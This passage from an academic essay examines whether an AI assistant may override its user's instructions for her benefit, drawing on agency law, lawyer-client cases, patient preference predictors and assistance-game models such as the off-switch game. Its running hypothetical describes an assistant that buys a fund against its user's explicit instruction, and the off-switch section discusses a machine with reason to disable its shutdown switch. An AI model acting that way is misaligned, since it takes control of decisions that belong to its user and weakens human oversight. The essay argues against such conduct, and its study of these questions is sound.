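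### Control, authority and instructions

American courts often follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of the common law. Under its definition, an agent agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A friend who buys Dana a birthday present acts for her benefit but isn't her agent, because she doesn't control what he buys. Dana keeps control over an agent after hiring him, so she can give him new instructions halfway through a job.

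An agent has actual authority to do something if, at the time, he reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants him to do it. Section 2.02 extends this authority to whatever is "necessary or incidental" to achieving the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency*, someone whose job is to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, even though nobody mentioned it, but may not buy a gaming system. If the agent knows what the principal means by her words, he must follow that meaning. Otherwise, he must interpret them as a reasonable person would in the circumstances.

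This leaves room for correcting mistakes. If Dana types her brother's old account number, the assistant can use the new one, because it knows whom she means to pay. But if she says "put £10,000 into my brother's bakery," the assistant can't interpret that as an instruction to buy an index fund because it predicts she would prefer one after a year's reflection. Nor can it justify buying the fund as incidental to her "real" objective of a secure future, because Section 2.02 requires the agent's understanding of her objectives to fit what she has communicated, including the instruction itself.

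Section 8.09 also requires agents to act only within their actual authority and to comply with all lawful instructions about what they do for the principal. It has no exception for foolish instructions. A human agent who bought the fund against Dana's instruction, as the assistant does in Variant B, would break both duties.

Agents also owe their principals loyalty, which means acting for the principal's benefit. This duty governs how an agent uses his authority and doesn't give him more of it. The assistant did, in a sense, buy the fund out of loyalty, but that didn't authorize the purchase.

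In Variant C, Dana gave no instruction about the £10,000, so the assistant's authority depends on what she had already let it do. If she had told it to invest spare cash, it had authority to buy the fund. That authority seemed to cover the Friday purchase too, which the assistant makes to preempt the decision Dana plans to make on Saturday. Under the Restatement's test it probably doesn't, because an assistant that knows Dana means to decide for herself on Saturday can hardly believe that she wants it to decide on Friday. So agency law can explain what is wrong with the Friday purchase, although the liberty view couldn't.

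### When the agent thinks an instruction is unwise

An agent who dislikes an instruction can ask what the principal meant, give her the facts, argue with her, or quit. Under the American Law Institute's rules, either side can end the agent's authority by telling the other, even if they had agreed otherwise, though quitting may still break a contract. A financial adviser whose client wants to move everything into cash might reassess how much risk the client can stand, offer to continue only as a planner, or end the relationship. But he can't stay in the job and invest the money in something else.

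Rather than quit, the assistant could decline to place this one order and tell Dana how to place it herself, which would be milder. This would still be paternalistic on Shiffrin's account if the assistant refused because it thought its judgment better than hers, as with the friend who won't help build the shelves. But Dana's money would stay where it was, and she could still buy the stake.

An agent's authority also ends when something happens that should lead him to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. Suppose the bakery burns down an hour after Dana sends her instruction. The assistant shouldn't buy the stake, even though she hasn't heard the news and withdrawn the instruction. Here the law lets an agent treat what the principal *would* say as a reason to stop, but not as permission to do something else. The fire takes away the assistant's authority to buy the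 stake without giving it authority to buy the fund, so it should hold the money and call her. Yudkowsky's rule for distant forecasts has a similar asymmetry.

The same rules are relevant to Variant E, where Dana had given the assistant a standing authorization to act on its estimate of what she would prefer on reflection. She can revoke it at any time, even if she had agreed not to, and the revocation takes effect as soon as the assistant has notice of it. The law recognizes a few irrevocable powers, such as a power that secures a debt, but these protect someone other than the person who granted them.

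A written document can keep an agent's authority in force after the principal loses the capacity to decide. That would have suited Ulysses, but it doesn't apply to Dana. Her request is a lawful instruction, so a human agent would have to follow it even if it leaves the rest of the authorization in place.

### Objectives and means

Lawyers have more room to disagree with the people they serve. Model Rule 1.2(a), as it appears in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), requires lawyers to abide by a client's decisions about the objectives of the representation and to consult the client about the means. It leaves the decision whether to settle a case to the client. In a criminal case, the client also decides, after consulting the lawyer:

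- how to plead;
- whether to give up the right to a jury trial;
- whether to testify.

A comment in the New Hampshire Courts' *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer* adds that this list isn't exclusive and that, depending on the facts, other important decisions will also bind the lawyer.

The rule requires lawyers to consult clients about means but not to obey them, so it doesn't settle who decides when they disagree. The D.C. Bar admits in a comment that nobody can always separate means from objectives. It advises lawyers to take responsibility for technical and tactical questions, but to defer to the client about expense and harm to third persons.

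That advice is useful in Dana's case, where it was unclear whether the bakery stake was an end or a means. Even if it is only a means, the choice depends on how much money she is willing to give up and what happens to her brother, and the D.C. comment would leave both to the client. The assistant can choose which broker to use and what time of day to place the order.

### A lawyer who chose the arguments

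The leading case on who chooses the means is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jones v. Barnes* (1983). A New York jury convicted David Barnes of robbery and assault, and the state court appointed a lawyer, Michael Melinger, for his appeal. Barnes sent Melinger a list of claims to raise. Melinger rejected most of them, explained why, named seven points he was considering and asked what Barnes thought. He argued three of the seven. He also gave the court a brief that Barnes had written, and Barnes later filed two more.

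A federal appeals court held that an appointed lawyer must argue every point the client asks for unless it is frivolous. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It accepted that the accused has the final say on how to plead, whether to have a jury, whether to testify and whether to appeal. But on appeal, the lawyer may choose the arguments, because weak arguments distract judges from strong ones and picking the best is a large part of a lawyer's job.

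Melinger therefore overruled Barnes about which arguments to make, for Barnes's own good, and the Constitution allowed it. Whether this was paternalistic on Shiffrin's account depends on whose decision it was. If the choice of arguments belongs to the lawyer, Melinger did not replace Barnes's judgment with his own. Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but thought that, ethically, a lawyer should give his best advice and then argue what the client wants. Barnes may therefore have had a moral complaint even though his lawyer met the constitutional requirements.

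*Jones* doesn't help the assistant much in Variant B, because the Court relied on a lawyer's skill in deciding what will persuade a judge. Dana isn't trying to persuade anyone, and the bakery stake is what she asked for, not one of several arguments for getting it.

### A client who said nothing

In 1984 Joe Elton Nixon confessed in detail to kidnapping and killing a woman in Florida. His public defender, Michael Corin, thought the evidence was overwhelming and tried to negotiate a guilty plea in exchange for a life sentence, but the prosecutors refused. Corin decided the best way to save Nixon's life was to admit the killing at trial, keep the jury's trust, and then ask for mercy because of Nixon's mental condition. He explained this plan to Nixon at least three times, and Nixon neither approved nor objected. Corin went ahead, and the jury recommended death.

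The Florida Supreme Court ordered a new trial because Nixon had never expressly agreed to the strategy. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Florida v. Nixon* (2004). It held that a lawyer must discuss such a strategy with the client, but may go ahead with a reasonable one if the client won't respond. The Court distinguished this from a guilty plea, which requires the defendant's express consent. Nixon still had a trial at which the state had to prove its case, and he could still appeal.

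Nixon's position is closest to Dana's in Variant C, because neither gave an instruction. But Corin had asked Nixon, whereas the assistant hadn't asked Dana. Nixon's trial was going ahead whether or not he spoke, so someone had to choose a defense, while Dana's £10,000 could have stayed in her account. *Nixon* would support the assistant better if the assistant had raised the matter several times, heard nothing back, and faced a deadline after which doing nothing would cost her a lot. Some decisions are so important that a client's silence never allows the lawyer to make them, even when the lawyer has good reason to think he knows what is best.

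### A client who objected

Louisiana charged Robert McCoy with murdering three members of his estranged wife's family in 2008. McCoy insisted he had been out of the state and that corrupt police had killed them. His lawyer, Larry English, thought the evidence was overwhelming and that the only way to avoid a death sentence was to admit that McCoy was the killer. McCoy was furious when he heard, and he tried to dismiss English two days before the trial, but the judge refused. English told the jury that McCoy had committed three murders, and McCoy then testified that he hadn't. The jury sentenced him to death.

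In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to give McCoy a new trial. His lawyer, English, had conceded guilt, the same strategy Corin used, and the justices accepted that he could reasonably think this gave McCoy the best chance of avoiding execution. But McCoy had made clear that he wanted to maintain his innocence. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, held that this was a choice about his objectives, not about how to achieve them. A defendant might dread admitting that he killed members of his family more than he dreads execution, or might prefer a tiny chance of acquittal to life in prison.

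This suggests an answer to Sunstein's problem, which is that the line between means and ends depends on how generally we describe someone's ends. English only corrected McCoy's means if McCoy's end was to stay alive, but replaced his end if it was to deny the killings. The majority resolved this by using the objective McCoy himself had stated. On that approach, the assistant can't treat the bakery as merely a means to some broader goal it attributes to Dana.

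A defendant who complains about a lawyer's mistakes normally has to show that they affected the outcome. McCoy didn't have to, because in the majority's view English had wronged him by taking over his decision, even if a different defense would have done no better. Groll makes the same kind of point about the doctor who respects Bob's refusal only because she agrees with it. Ginsburg quoted an earlier opinion's remark that "an assistant, however expert, is still an assistant."

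Justice Alito, in dissent, thought the majority had misdescribed the case. English admitted the killings but did not concede the whole charge, because he argued that McCoy lacked the intent required for first-degree murder. McCoy's new lawyers accepted that English could have said nothing about who killed the victims and argued only about intent. Alito saw almost no practical difference between that approach and English's, since the jury would have understood what the silence meant. He also predicted that the right would matter mostly to irrational defendants facing execution.

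Alito is probably right that the jury would have drawn much the same conclusion either way. But McCoy also objected to what his own lawyer said on his behalf. English doubted that McCoy was competent to stand trial, but the court had found that he was. Once a client passes that test, the lawyer can't use further doubts about his judgment to take over the defense. Quong's defenders want us to treat people's capacity to run their own lives the same way, as a threshold that most adults meet.

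English, like Dana's assistant in Variant B, overrode a competent person's explicit instruction for that person's good. English at least told McCoy beforehand. The comparison isn't exact, because McCoy had a constitutional right at a trial where the state was trying to execute him, while Dana can reverse the purchase for free. But English also hoped to secure a far larger benefit. If saving a client's life doesn't entitle a lawyer to override him, a better return on £10,000 is a weak reason for the assistant to override Dana.

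### Why trustees are different

Trustees can lawfully refuse what a competent adult asks for. Suppose Dana's grandmother leaves £50,000 in trust and lets the trustee pay out whatever he thinks will benefit Dana. The grandmother, who sets up the trust, is the settlor, and Dana is the beneficiary. If Dana asks for £10,000 to put into the bakery, the trustee may consider the request and say no. He must act in good faith and for the purposes of the trust, but he isn't under Dana's control.

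The trustee's power comes from the grandmother, who owned the money and could attach conditions to it. Her trust resembles the father's bequest in Dworkin's example. She may be condescending, and the trustee's refusal may be paternalistic on Quong's account, but neither disobeys an instruction that Dana was entitled to give.

Legal systems differ on how long a settlor's judgment should bind a competent adult. Under a rule that English courts trace to *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), an adult who is the only beneficiary and is entitled to the whole fund can demand the property and end the trust. American courts are more likely to keep the trust in place if ending it would defeat an important purpose the settlor had. But if Dana had set up the trust with her own money and only for herself, American courts would generally let her end it too, since she would be overriding only her own wishes.

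A trustee can therefore refuse Dana only because the grandmother who set up the trust had the right to decide about the money. When Dana uses her assistant, the money is her own. If the assistant's developer wrote a rule telling it to protect customers from bad investments, the developer would be restricting Dana's use of her money as the grandmother did, but without the grandmother's right to do so.

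### Applying these duties to AI assistants

Several legal scholars want to use agency law to govern AI systems. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds familiar problems in these systems, where the agent knows things the principal doesn't, has discretion, and may not be loyal. Mark Riedl and Deven Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have worked hard on getting software to do what people want, but have thought much less about loyalty and about the outsiders an agent deals with. Lang's worry that a personalized adviser might secretly serve someone else's values is also about loyalty.

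The American Law Institute's rules would give Dana useful protection if they applied. An agent may not take a material benefit from a third party for the principal's business, so the assistant couldn't collect a commission for steering her into a fund. Its developer couldn't easily avoid this rule through small print, either. A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but the agent must first disclose the material facts, and the consent must cover a specific act or a type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

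The main objection is that these rules assume the agent is a person or company that can be held liable. The Restatement defines an agent as a "person" who consents to act for another. Courts can order a dishonest broker to pay damages, and regulators can take away his license. An AI assistant has no money, license or reputation to lose. Kolt likewise doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions people can't easily interpret.

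One answer is to treat the assistant as a tool and hold the company that runs it responsible. This makes more sense than treating it as Dana's tool, because then the fund purchase would look like a malfunction in something she chose to use, and she might have to bear the cost herself. Agency law already has a model for this in the subagent, whom an agent appoints to do part of the work. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If the company undertakes to manage Dana's money and uses software to do it, she could hold the company to the duties of an agent, whatever the software is.

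*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the law could also place duties on AI systems without making them legal persons. Developers would then have to build systems that comply, so the rules would work through design as well as through the threat of a lawsuit. This seems feasible for section 8.09, since a developer can test whether an assistant follows lawful instructions even when it predicts the customer will regret them.

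The objection about liability is therefore mostly about remedies. It doesn't change who should decide what, and good intentions would not be a defense for a human broker who did what the assistant did in Variant B. But it matters which duties lawmakers borrow. A law that required only loyalty would forbid commissions and hidden sponsors, but an assistant that bought the fund purely for Dana's benefit could claim to comply with it. To protect her choice of the bakery, the law would also have to require assistants to follow instructions.

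## Deciding for patients by predicting what they would want

Agency law assumes that the principal can give instructions. Many patients can't, because they are unconscious, confused or in the late stages of dementia, so doctors and relatives have long had to act on what they predict the patient would want.

### When a prediction may settle the matter

A competent patient decides about her own treatment. If she loses the ability to decide, doctors look for an advance directive, in which she said beforehand what treatment she would accept or refuse. If she left none, or it doesn't cover her situation, a surrogate, usually a close relative, tries to make the decision she would have made. This standard is called substituted judgment. (Surrogates are supposed to keep their own judgment out of the decision, so despite its name, the standard is nearly the opposite of what Shiffrin describes.) If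 nobody can tell what the patient would have decided, the surrogate or doctor chooses what would be best for her overall, which is the best-interests standard.

English law merges the last two steps. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires anyone deciding for a person who lacks capacity to act in her best interests, and to consider her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values when working out what those interests are.

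The Act also makes it hard to reach that stage. Others must assume that an adult has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it, and they can't treat her as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help her decide. They also can't infer incapacity merely from an unwise decision. So a competent patient may refuse an operation even if everyone expects that she would accept it after more thought.

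A patient needs to know what she is deciding about. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), Nadine Montgomery sued over severe injuries her son suffered at birth. The UK Supreme Court decided the case, which was Scottish, and English courts also follow its rule. Montgomery had diabetes, which made it more likely that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during delivery. Her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, didn't warn her of this risk. She explained that women who were told about it would ask for caesareans, which she thought weren't in their interests. Dr McLellan had predicted what informed patients would choose and treated that prediction as a reason not to inform them.

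The UK Supreme Court ruled for Montgomery, holding that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Doctors may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health, but they may not withhold it to stop her from making a choice they disagree with.

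### How often relatives are right

Researchers usually test surrogates by asking patients what they would want in an imagined situation, such as a long coma after a stroke, and separately asking their relatives to predict the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

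Later work found similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71 percent, with a range of 33 to 100 percent. Some of the studies it covers found that discussion helped. In one study of 50 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, so the 2006 finding about discussion may not hold everywhere.

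Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, analyzed answers from 667 people aged 50 and over in a Swiss survey that also questioned their partners. More than 80 percent thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Yet 27 percent were wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation, and 42 percent misjudged whether choosing where to die was important to their partner. Respondents did best on life-prolonging treatment for someone unlikely to regain capacity, where 81 percent gave the right answer and most of the rest said they didn't know. But about 95 percent of respondents would refuse such treatment, so always guessing "refuse" would have been more accurate.

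People mispredict their partners' wishes partly because they assume their partners are like them. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life choices for themselves and to predict their partner's. Their predictions were similar to their own choices. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside.

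These figures also depend on what people say about illnesses they don't yet have. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30 percent of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A relative who correctly reports what a patient said last year may therefore be wrong about what the patient would say now.

### Statistical and personalized predictors

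If relatives wrongly predict what a patient would want a third of the time, a computer might do better. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested a rule based on surveys of the American public. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment only if she had at least a 1 percent chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate. The rule used no information about individual patients, but it was right in 78.5 percent of cases, compared with 78.4 percent for surrogates in the same cases. These cases were easier than those in the full review.

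Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their treatment preferences, and a statistical model would then predict an incapacitated patient's preferences from characteristics such as age, education and religion.

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) trained three such models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation, using data on 1,811 people from the Swiss part of the survey that Meier and colleagues used. One model used demographic data, one used data that health records usually contain, and one used richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted this more accurately than the participants' partners did, and the best was 70.6 percent accurate. But 63 percent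 of the people in Meier and colleagues' sample wanted resuscitation, so always predicting "yes" would probably have achieved an accuracy in the low sixties. The models had learned only a little about who differs from the majority.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a more personal version, which would further train a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records and interviews, and ask it what she would want. They haven't yet finished and tested a detailed prototype, so most of the evidence comes from simpler experiments.

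Two of these used GPT-4, which is several generations behind current models, and simulated patients. Researchers generated the simulated patients' choices from real patients' answers. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed the model 28 choices between cancer treatments by each of 50 simulated patients. It predicted 70.5 percent of their other choices correctly. With only five examples, it did little better than chance. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same team had GPT-4 predict which of two donor kidneys each of 605 simulated patients would accept. It was right 75.5 percent of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80 percent after seeing five. Real patients may be less consistent than simulated ones.

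In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people and built a simulation of each. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that about 85 percent accuracy on medical choices would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the study's 85 percent is measured relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80 percent of their answers, a simulation at that level gets 68 percent right (0.85 × 80), which is no better than the relatives in the 2006 review, though the questions were different.

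A low average error can also be misleading. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tests whether language models can answer a personality questionnaire as a particular person would. Many models' answers stayed close to the population average. Such a model makes small errors for most people and large ones for unusual people, who have the most to gain from a personalized predictor.

### Whether a correct forecast respects the patient

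Critics object that even if a predictor were always right, its output wouldn't be the patient's decision, because she hasn't made one. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss predictor, argued that respecting her autonomy requires understanding and applying the personal reasoning behind her preferences. They doubted that a language model could do this.

Earp and colleagues answer that relatives often can't reconstruct that reasoning either. If Grandpa wouldn't want treatment in a coma with less than a 25 percent chance of full recovery, it helps to know this even if nobody knows why. A predictor might also find evidence for the family to assess, such as an old email in which he said he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate.

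A more basic reply is that an incapacitated patient can't decide anything now, so acting on a prediction of what she would want doesn't bypass a decision of hers. If the doctors ignore the prediction, her treatment will depend on someone else's idea of what is good for her. In Enoch's terms, her hypothetical consent can keep her treatment in line with her deep commitments, though it can't give her the last word.

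This reply justifies using a forecast when there is nothing better, but it doesn't make the forecast equivalent to a decision. Medical practice usually gives a patient's own decision more authority. Doctors normally follow an advance directive, even a ten-year-old one, because the patient made it, and they need evidence that she changed her mind, or that it doesn't fit the situation, before setting it aside. If only accuracy mattered, a good enough predictor should override the directive without that evidence.

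It is also unclear what a predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues want treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, rather than whatever she would actually have chosen, so, like Enoch, they wouldn't let a fear of needles rule it out. The predictor is then estimating an idealized preference. But the accuracy figures come from comparing predictions with the choices people said they would make, so they don't measure how well a predictor identifies anyone's deeper values.

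Surrogates seem to want help with decisions without giving up control of them. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of using predictors, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. The other five wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on their patients' best interests rather than on what the patients would have chosen.

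### Supported decision-making and Rose

Many disability-rights advocates want to abolish surrogate decision-making rather than make it more accurate. They appeal to Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006). In 2014 the UN committee on those rights interpreted the article as prohibiting surrogate decision-making and calling for supported decision-making instead. In supported decision-making, others help a person understand her options and express a choice, but the choice remains hers.

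*Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect* (Barclay, 2024) sets out the case for this change. Surrogates have often decided for people who could have decided with help, which also kept those people from learning to decide. Some surrogates abuse their power, and well-meaning ones let their own values distort their judgment. Taking decisions away from people who already face stigma can also be insulting, especially when the law does it.

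Barclay uses Groll's distinction to explain what the advocates want. A surrogate who follows Carl's wishes because that is best for him is still the one deciding, whereas support is meant to make Carl's own will structurally decisive. On this view, even a perfect preference predictor would only help a surrogate decide better for someone else.

But Barclay denies that surrogate decision-making always shows less respect. Rose, a woman of 50 with a cognitive disability, had painful, swollen legs and was then diagnosed with lymphoma. She was terrified of doctors and refused treatment. She believed that her legs hurt because people shot at them whenever she went out, and Barclay doubts that she understood that she would die. Her caregivers explained the illness at length but concluded that they had to respect her decision, and she died of the lymphoma.

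Barclay isn't arguing that Rose should have been forced to have chemotherapy. A surrogate might also have decided against it because the distress would have been intolerable. But a surrogate would have had to consider Rose's life and well-being, whereas treating her will as decisive excluded them from the decision. Because people with cognitive disabilities often receive poor medical care, Barclay thinks that excluding them can express the attitude that these patients' lives matter less.

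The caregivers could object that they meant only to respect Rose's agency. Barclay replies, much as Cornell would, that an act can express an attitude nobody intended. The objection still has some force, since the caregivers had tried hard to help her. Barclay's stronger point is that Rose never understood what she was refusing. But someone had to judge that no further support would have helped her understand, and surrogates have often reached that conclusion too quickly. English law partly guards against this by requiring others to first take all practicable steps to help the person decide.

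Barclay also criticizes a proposal by the philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis to have a trustee reason on behalf of a person with profound cognitive disabilities, much as an artificial leg does the work of a missing one. Barclay compares this to Ken, who confidently tells everyone what his partner wants. Even if Ken is often right, he acts as though her mind contained little that he can't see. The same criticism could be made of a language model presented as a patient's "digital psychological twin." Earp and colleagues avoid much of this criticism by treating the predictor as a fallible source of evidence, to be used alongside relatives and doctors.

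### When the patient could simply be asked

Ken's behavior is worse because his partner can speak for herself. The same would be true of a hospital that used a preference predictor on a patient who was awake and competent. Seventy percent accuracy is respectable when the alternative is a relative who is right about as often, but poor when the hospital could ask the patient. The hospital also couldn't justify using the predictor by saying that she is unable to decide.

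Predictions can still help before she decides. *Montgomery* requires doctors to consider which risks this particular patient would find significant, and that is a prediction about her. If her records show that she sings in a choir, a surgeon should mention even a small risk to her voice. The prediction affects what the surgeon tells her, and she decides whether to have the operation. In Variant A, the assistant uses its prediction the same way.

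A predictor could also draft an advance directive for her to correct and approve while she is competent, a suggestion that Earp and colleagues credit to Ballantyne and Style. Her approval would then give the directive its authority, however accurate the forecast was. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), Sim, Quek and colleagues went further and had 15 people train an AI agent to act as their proxy in planning future care. They concluded that designers need to keep users' expectations realistic and provide oversight of when such an agent starts and stops acting. A medical proxy usually starts acting when the patient loses capacity, which Dana never does in Variant E.

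Researchers measure a predictor's accuracy by comparing its predictions with what competent people say they want. If it disagrees with a competent patient who has the same information, that method counts the predictor as wrong. A high accuracy score therefore doesn't show that its predictions are better than such a patient's own judgment, even if the patient is frightened or in a hurry. Similarly, a developer who tested Dana's assistant against the decisions customers make after reading a company's accounts couldn't use the results to justify overriding a customer who had read those accounts.

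## Instructions as commands or as evidence in models of AI assistance

A patient preference predictor only produces a forecast, which doctors and relatives can use or ignore. Dana's assistant also has to decide what to do when its forecast conflicts with her instruction. Computer scientists have modeled that decision mathematically, treating an instruction as evidence.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the danger of giving a machine the wrong goal, as when King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got it. The paper therefore proposes a machine with no fixed list of goals, which plays a cooperative game with a person, now usually called an assistance game. Both receive the same payoff, which is whatever the person values, but only she knows what that is. The machine starts with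 a probability for each thing she might value and revises these probabilities as it observes what she does and says.

Suppose Dana's instructions conflict with what she would prefer on reflection one time in three. She is then twice as likely to ask for the bakery when she would prefer it on reflection as when she would prefer the fund. If the assistant was 60 percent confident that she would prefer the fund, its confidence drops to about 43 percent when she asks for the bakery, so it buys the bakery stake. If it was 80 percent confident, its confidence drops only to about 67 percent, and it buys the fund. This matches Variant D to within a few percentage points.

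The person, in turn, has a reason to choose her actions for what the machine will learn from them. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, someone makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Say she values a paperclip at 51p and a staple at 49p. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, but the robot might infer from this that she strongly prefers them and make 90 more, worth £45.90 to her. If she makes one of each, she loses 2p, but the robot may then make 50 of each, worth £50 to her.

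This is harmless with paperclips, but it would be an odd way for Dana to manage her own money. She would have to work out what to say to get her own instruction carried out. "Buy the bakery stake" might not change the forecast enough, and she might need to say, "I've read the accounts and I'd help him even if I lost it all."

### Why the machine defers, and when it stops

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used the model to study when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0.

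Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the machine first asks a person who never errs, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine gains 4 by deferring because she stops the action when it is bad.

Now suppose she answers wrongly with probability p. She allows a good action with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p. Asking is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p = 6 − 10p, which is more than 2 only when p is below 0.4.

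The threshold of 0.4 is also the machine's own chance of being wrong. With these payoffs, a machine that favors acting will defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is, so the threshold falls as its confidence rises:

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking | Asking stops paying when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 2 | 6 − 10p | 0.40 |
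| 80 percent | 6 | 8 − 10p | 0.20 |
| 95 percent | 9 | 9.5 − 10p | 0.05 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a subtler model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the trade-off is similar. They accept that a machine sometimes shouldn't defer, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also show that a machine certain of what someone wants has no reason to defer to her if she sometimes makes mistakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, likewise found that when people reason imperfectly, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

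Designers can't fix this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that, in their model, the machine can learn about the person only from her decision. If it could learn about her in other ways, as Dana's assistant can from years of records, it might have a reason to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

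If Dana's instruction has authority, no such threshold applies. The assistant buys the bakery stake whether it is 60 or 99 percent confident in the fund, and no matter how often she has been wrong. An agent's legal duty to follow lawful instructions works this way. In Groll's terms, Dana's will is then structurally decisive, while in the assistance game it is at most substantially decisive.

If the assistant is 95 percent confident and Dana errs one time in five, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 7.5. Letting her decide therefore leaves her 1.5 worse off on average, judged by her own reflective preferences. People who think she should have the last word ought to acknowledge this loss.

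But that calculation needs an estimate of how often Dana errs, and the assistant can't get one from her behavior without first assuming something about her mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simple explanations can't rule out that people act against what they want. If Dana keeps investing in relatives' businesses, she may be a generous woman who rarely errs or a cautious one who errs every time.

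### Should robots be obedient?

The off-switch game covers a single decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) covers a series of them. In its model, a person gives an order at each step, and the robot either follows it or does something else. She values each action by a weighted sum of its features, such as cost and speed. The robot doesn't know the weights and estimates them from her orders. She usually orders what is best for her but sometimes makes mistakes, and her worst mistakes are the rarest.

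Milli and colleagues proved that the ideal robot does at least as well, on average, for the person it serves as one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if she never errs. As the robot learns her preferences, it obeys less. Eventually it follows her orders only when they match what it would have done anyway, so they make no difference. People who make more mistakes benefit more from the robot in the end, though it takes longer to learn what they want.

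These results assume that the robot has the right list of features. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues removed some features from the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. So if Dana's assistant tracks return and risk but not what she owes her brother, it will take her instruction for a mistake and override her because its model is too simple.

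They also proposed a way to detect the problem. One common method of estimating the weights makes a robot follow nearly any first order that could make sense for someone. The robot can therefore obey the first ten orders while checking whether it would have followed each one had it come first. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Groll would disagree with the "for now", because his reason for following Dana's instruction still holds when the forecasts improve.

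### Assistance games since 2025

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without showing it which of more than 10^400 possible plans they were following. Human players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

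The assistant's handling of corrections particularly impressed players. When it built a wall too high and the player broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. An assistant that took the correction literally would have left them in place. Treating behavior as evidence works well here, but each player had a blueprint that defined success, and Dana has none against which anyone could check the assistant's forecast.

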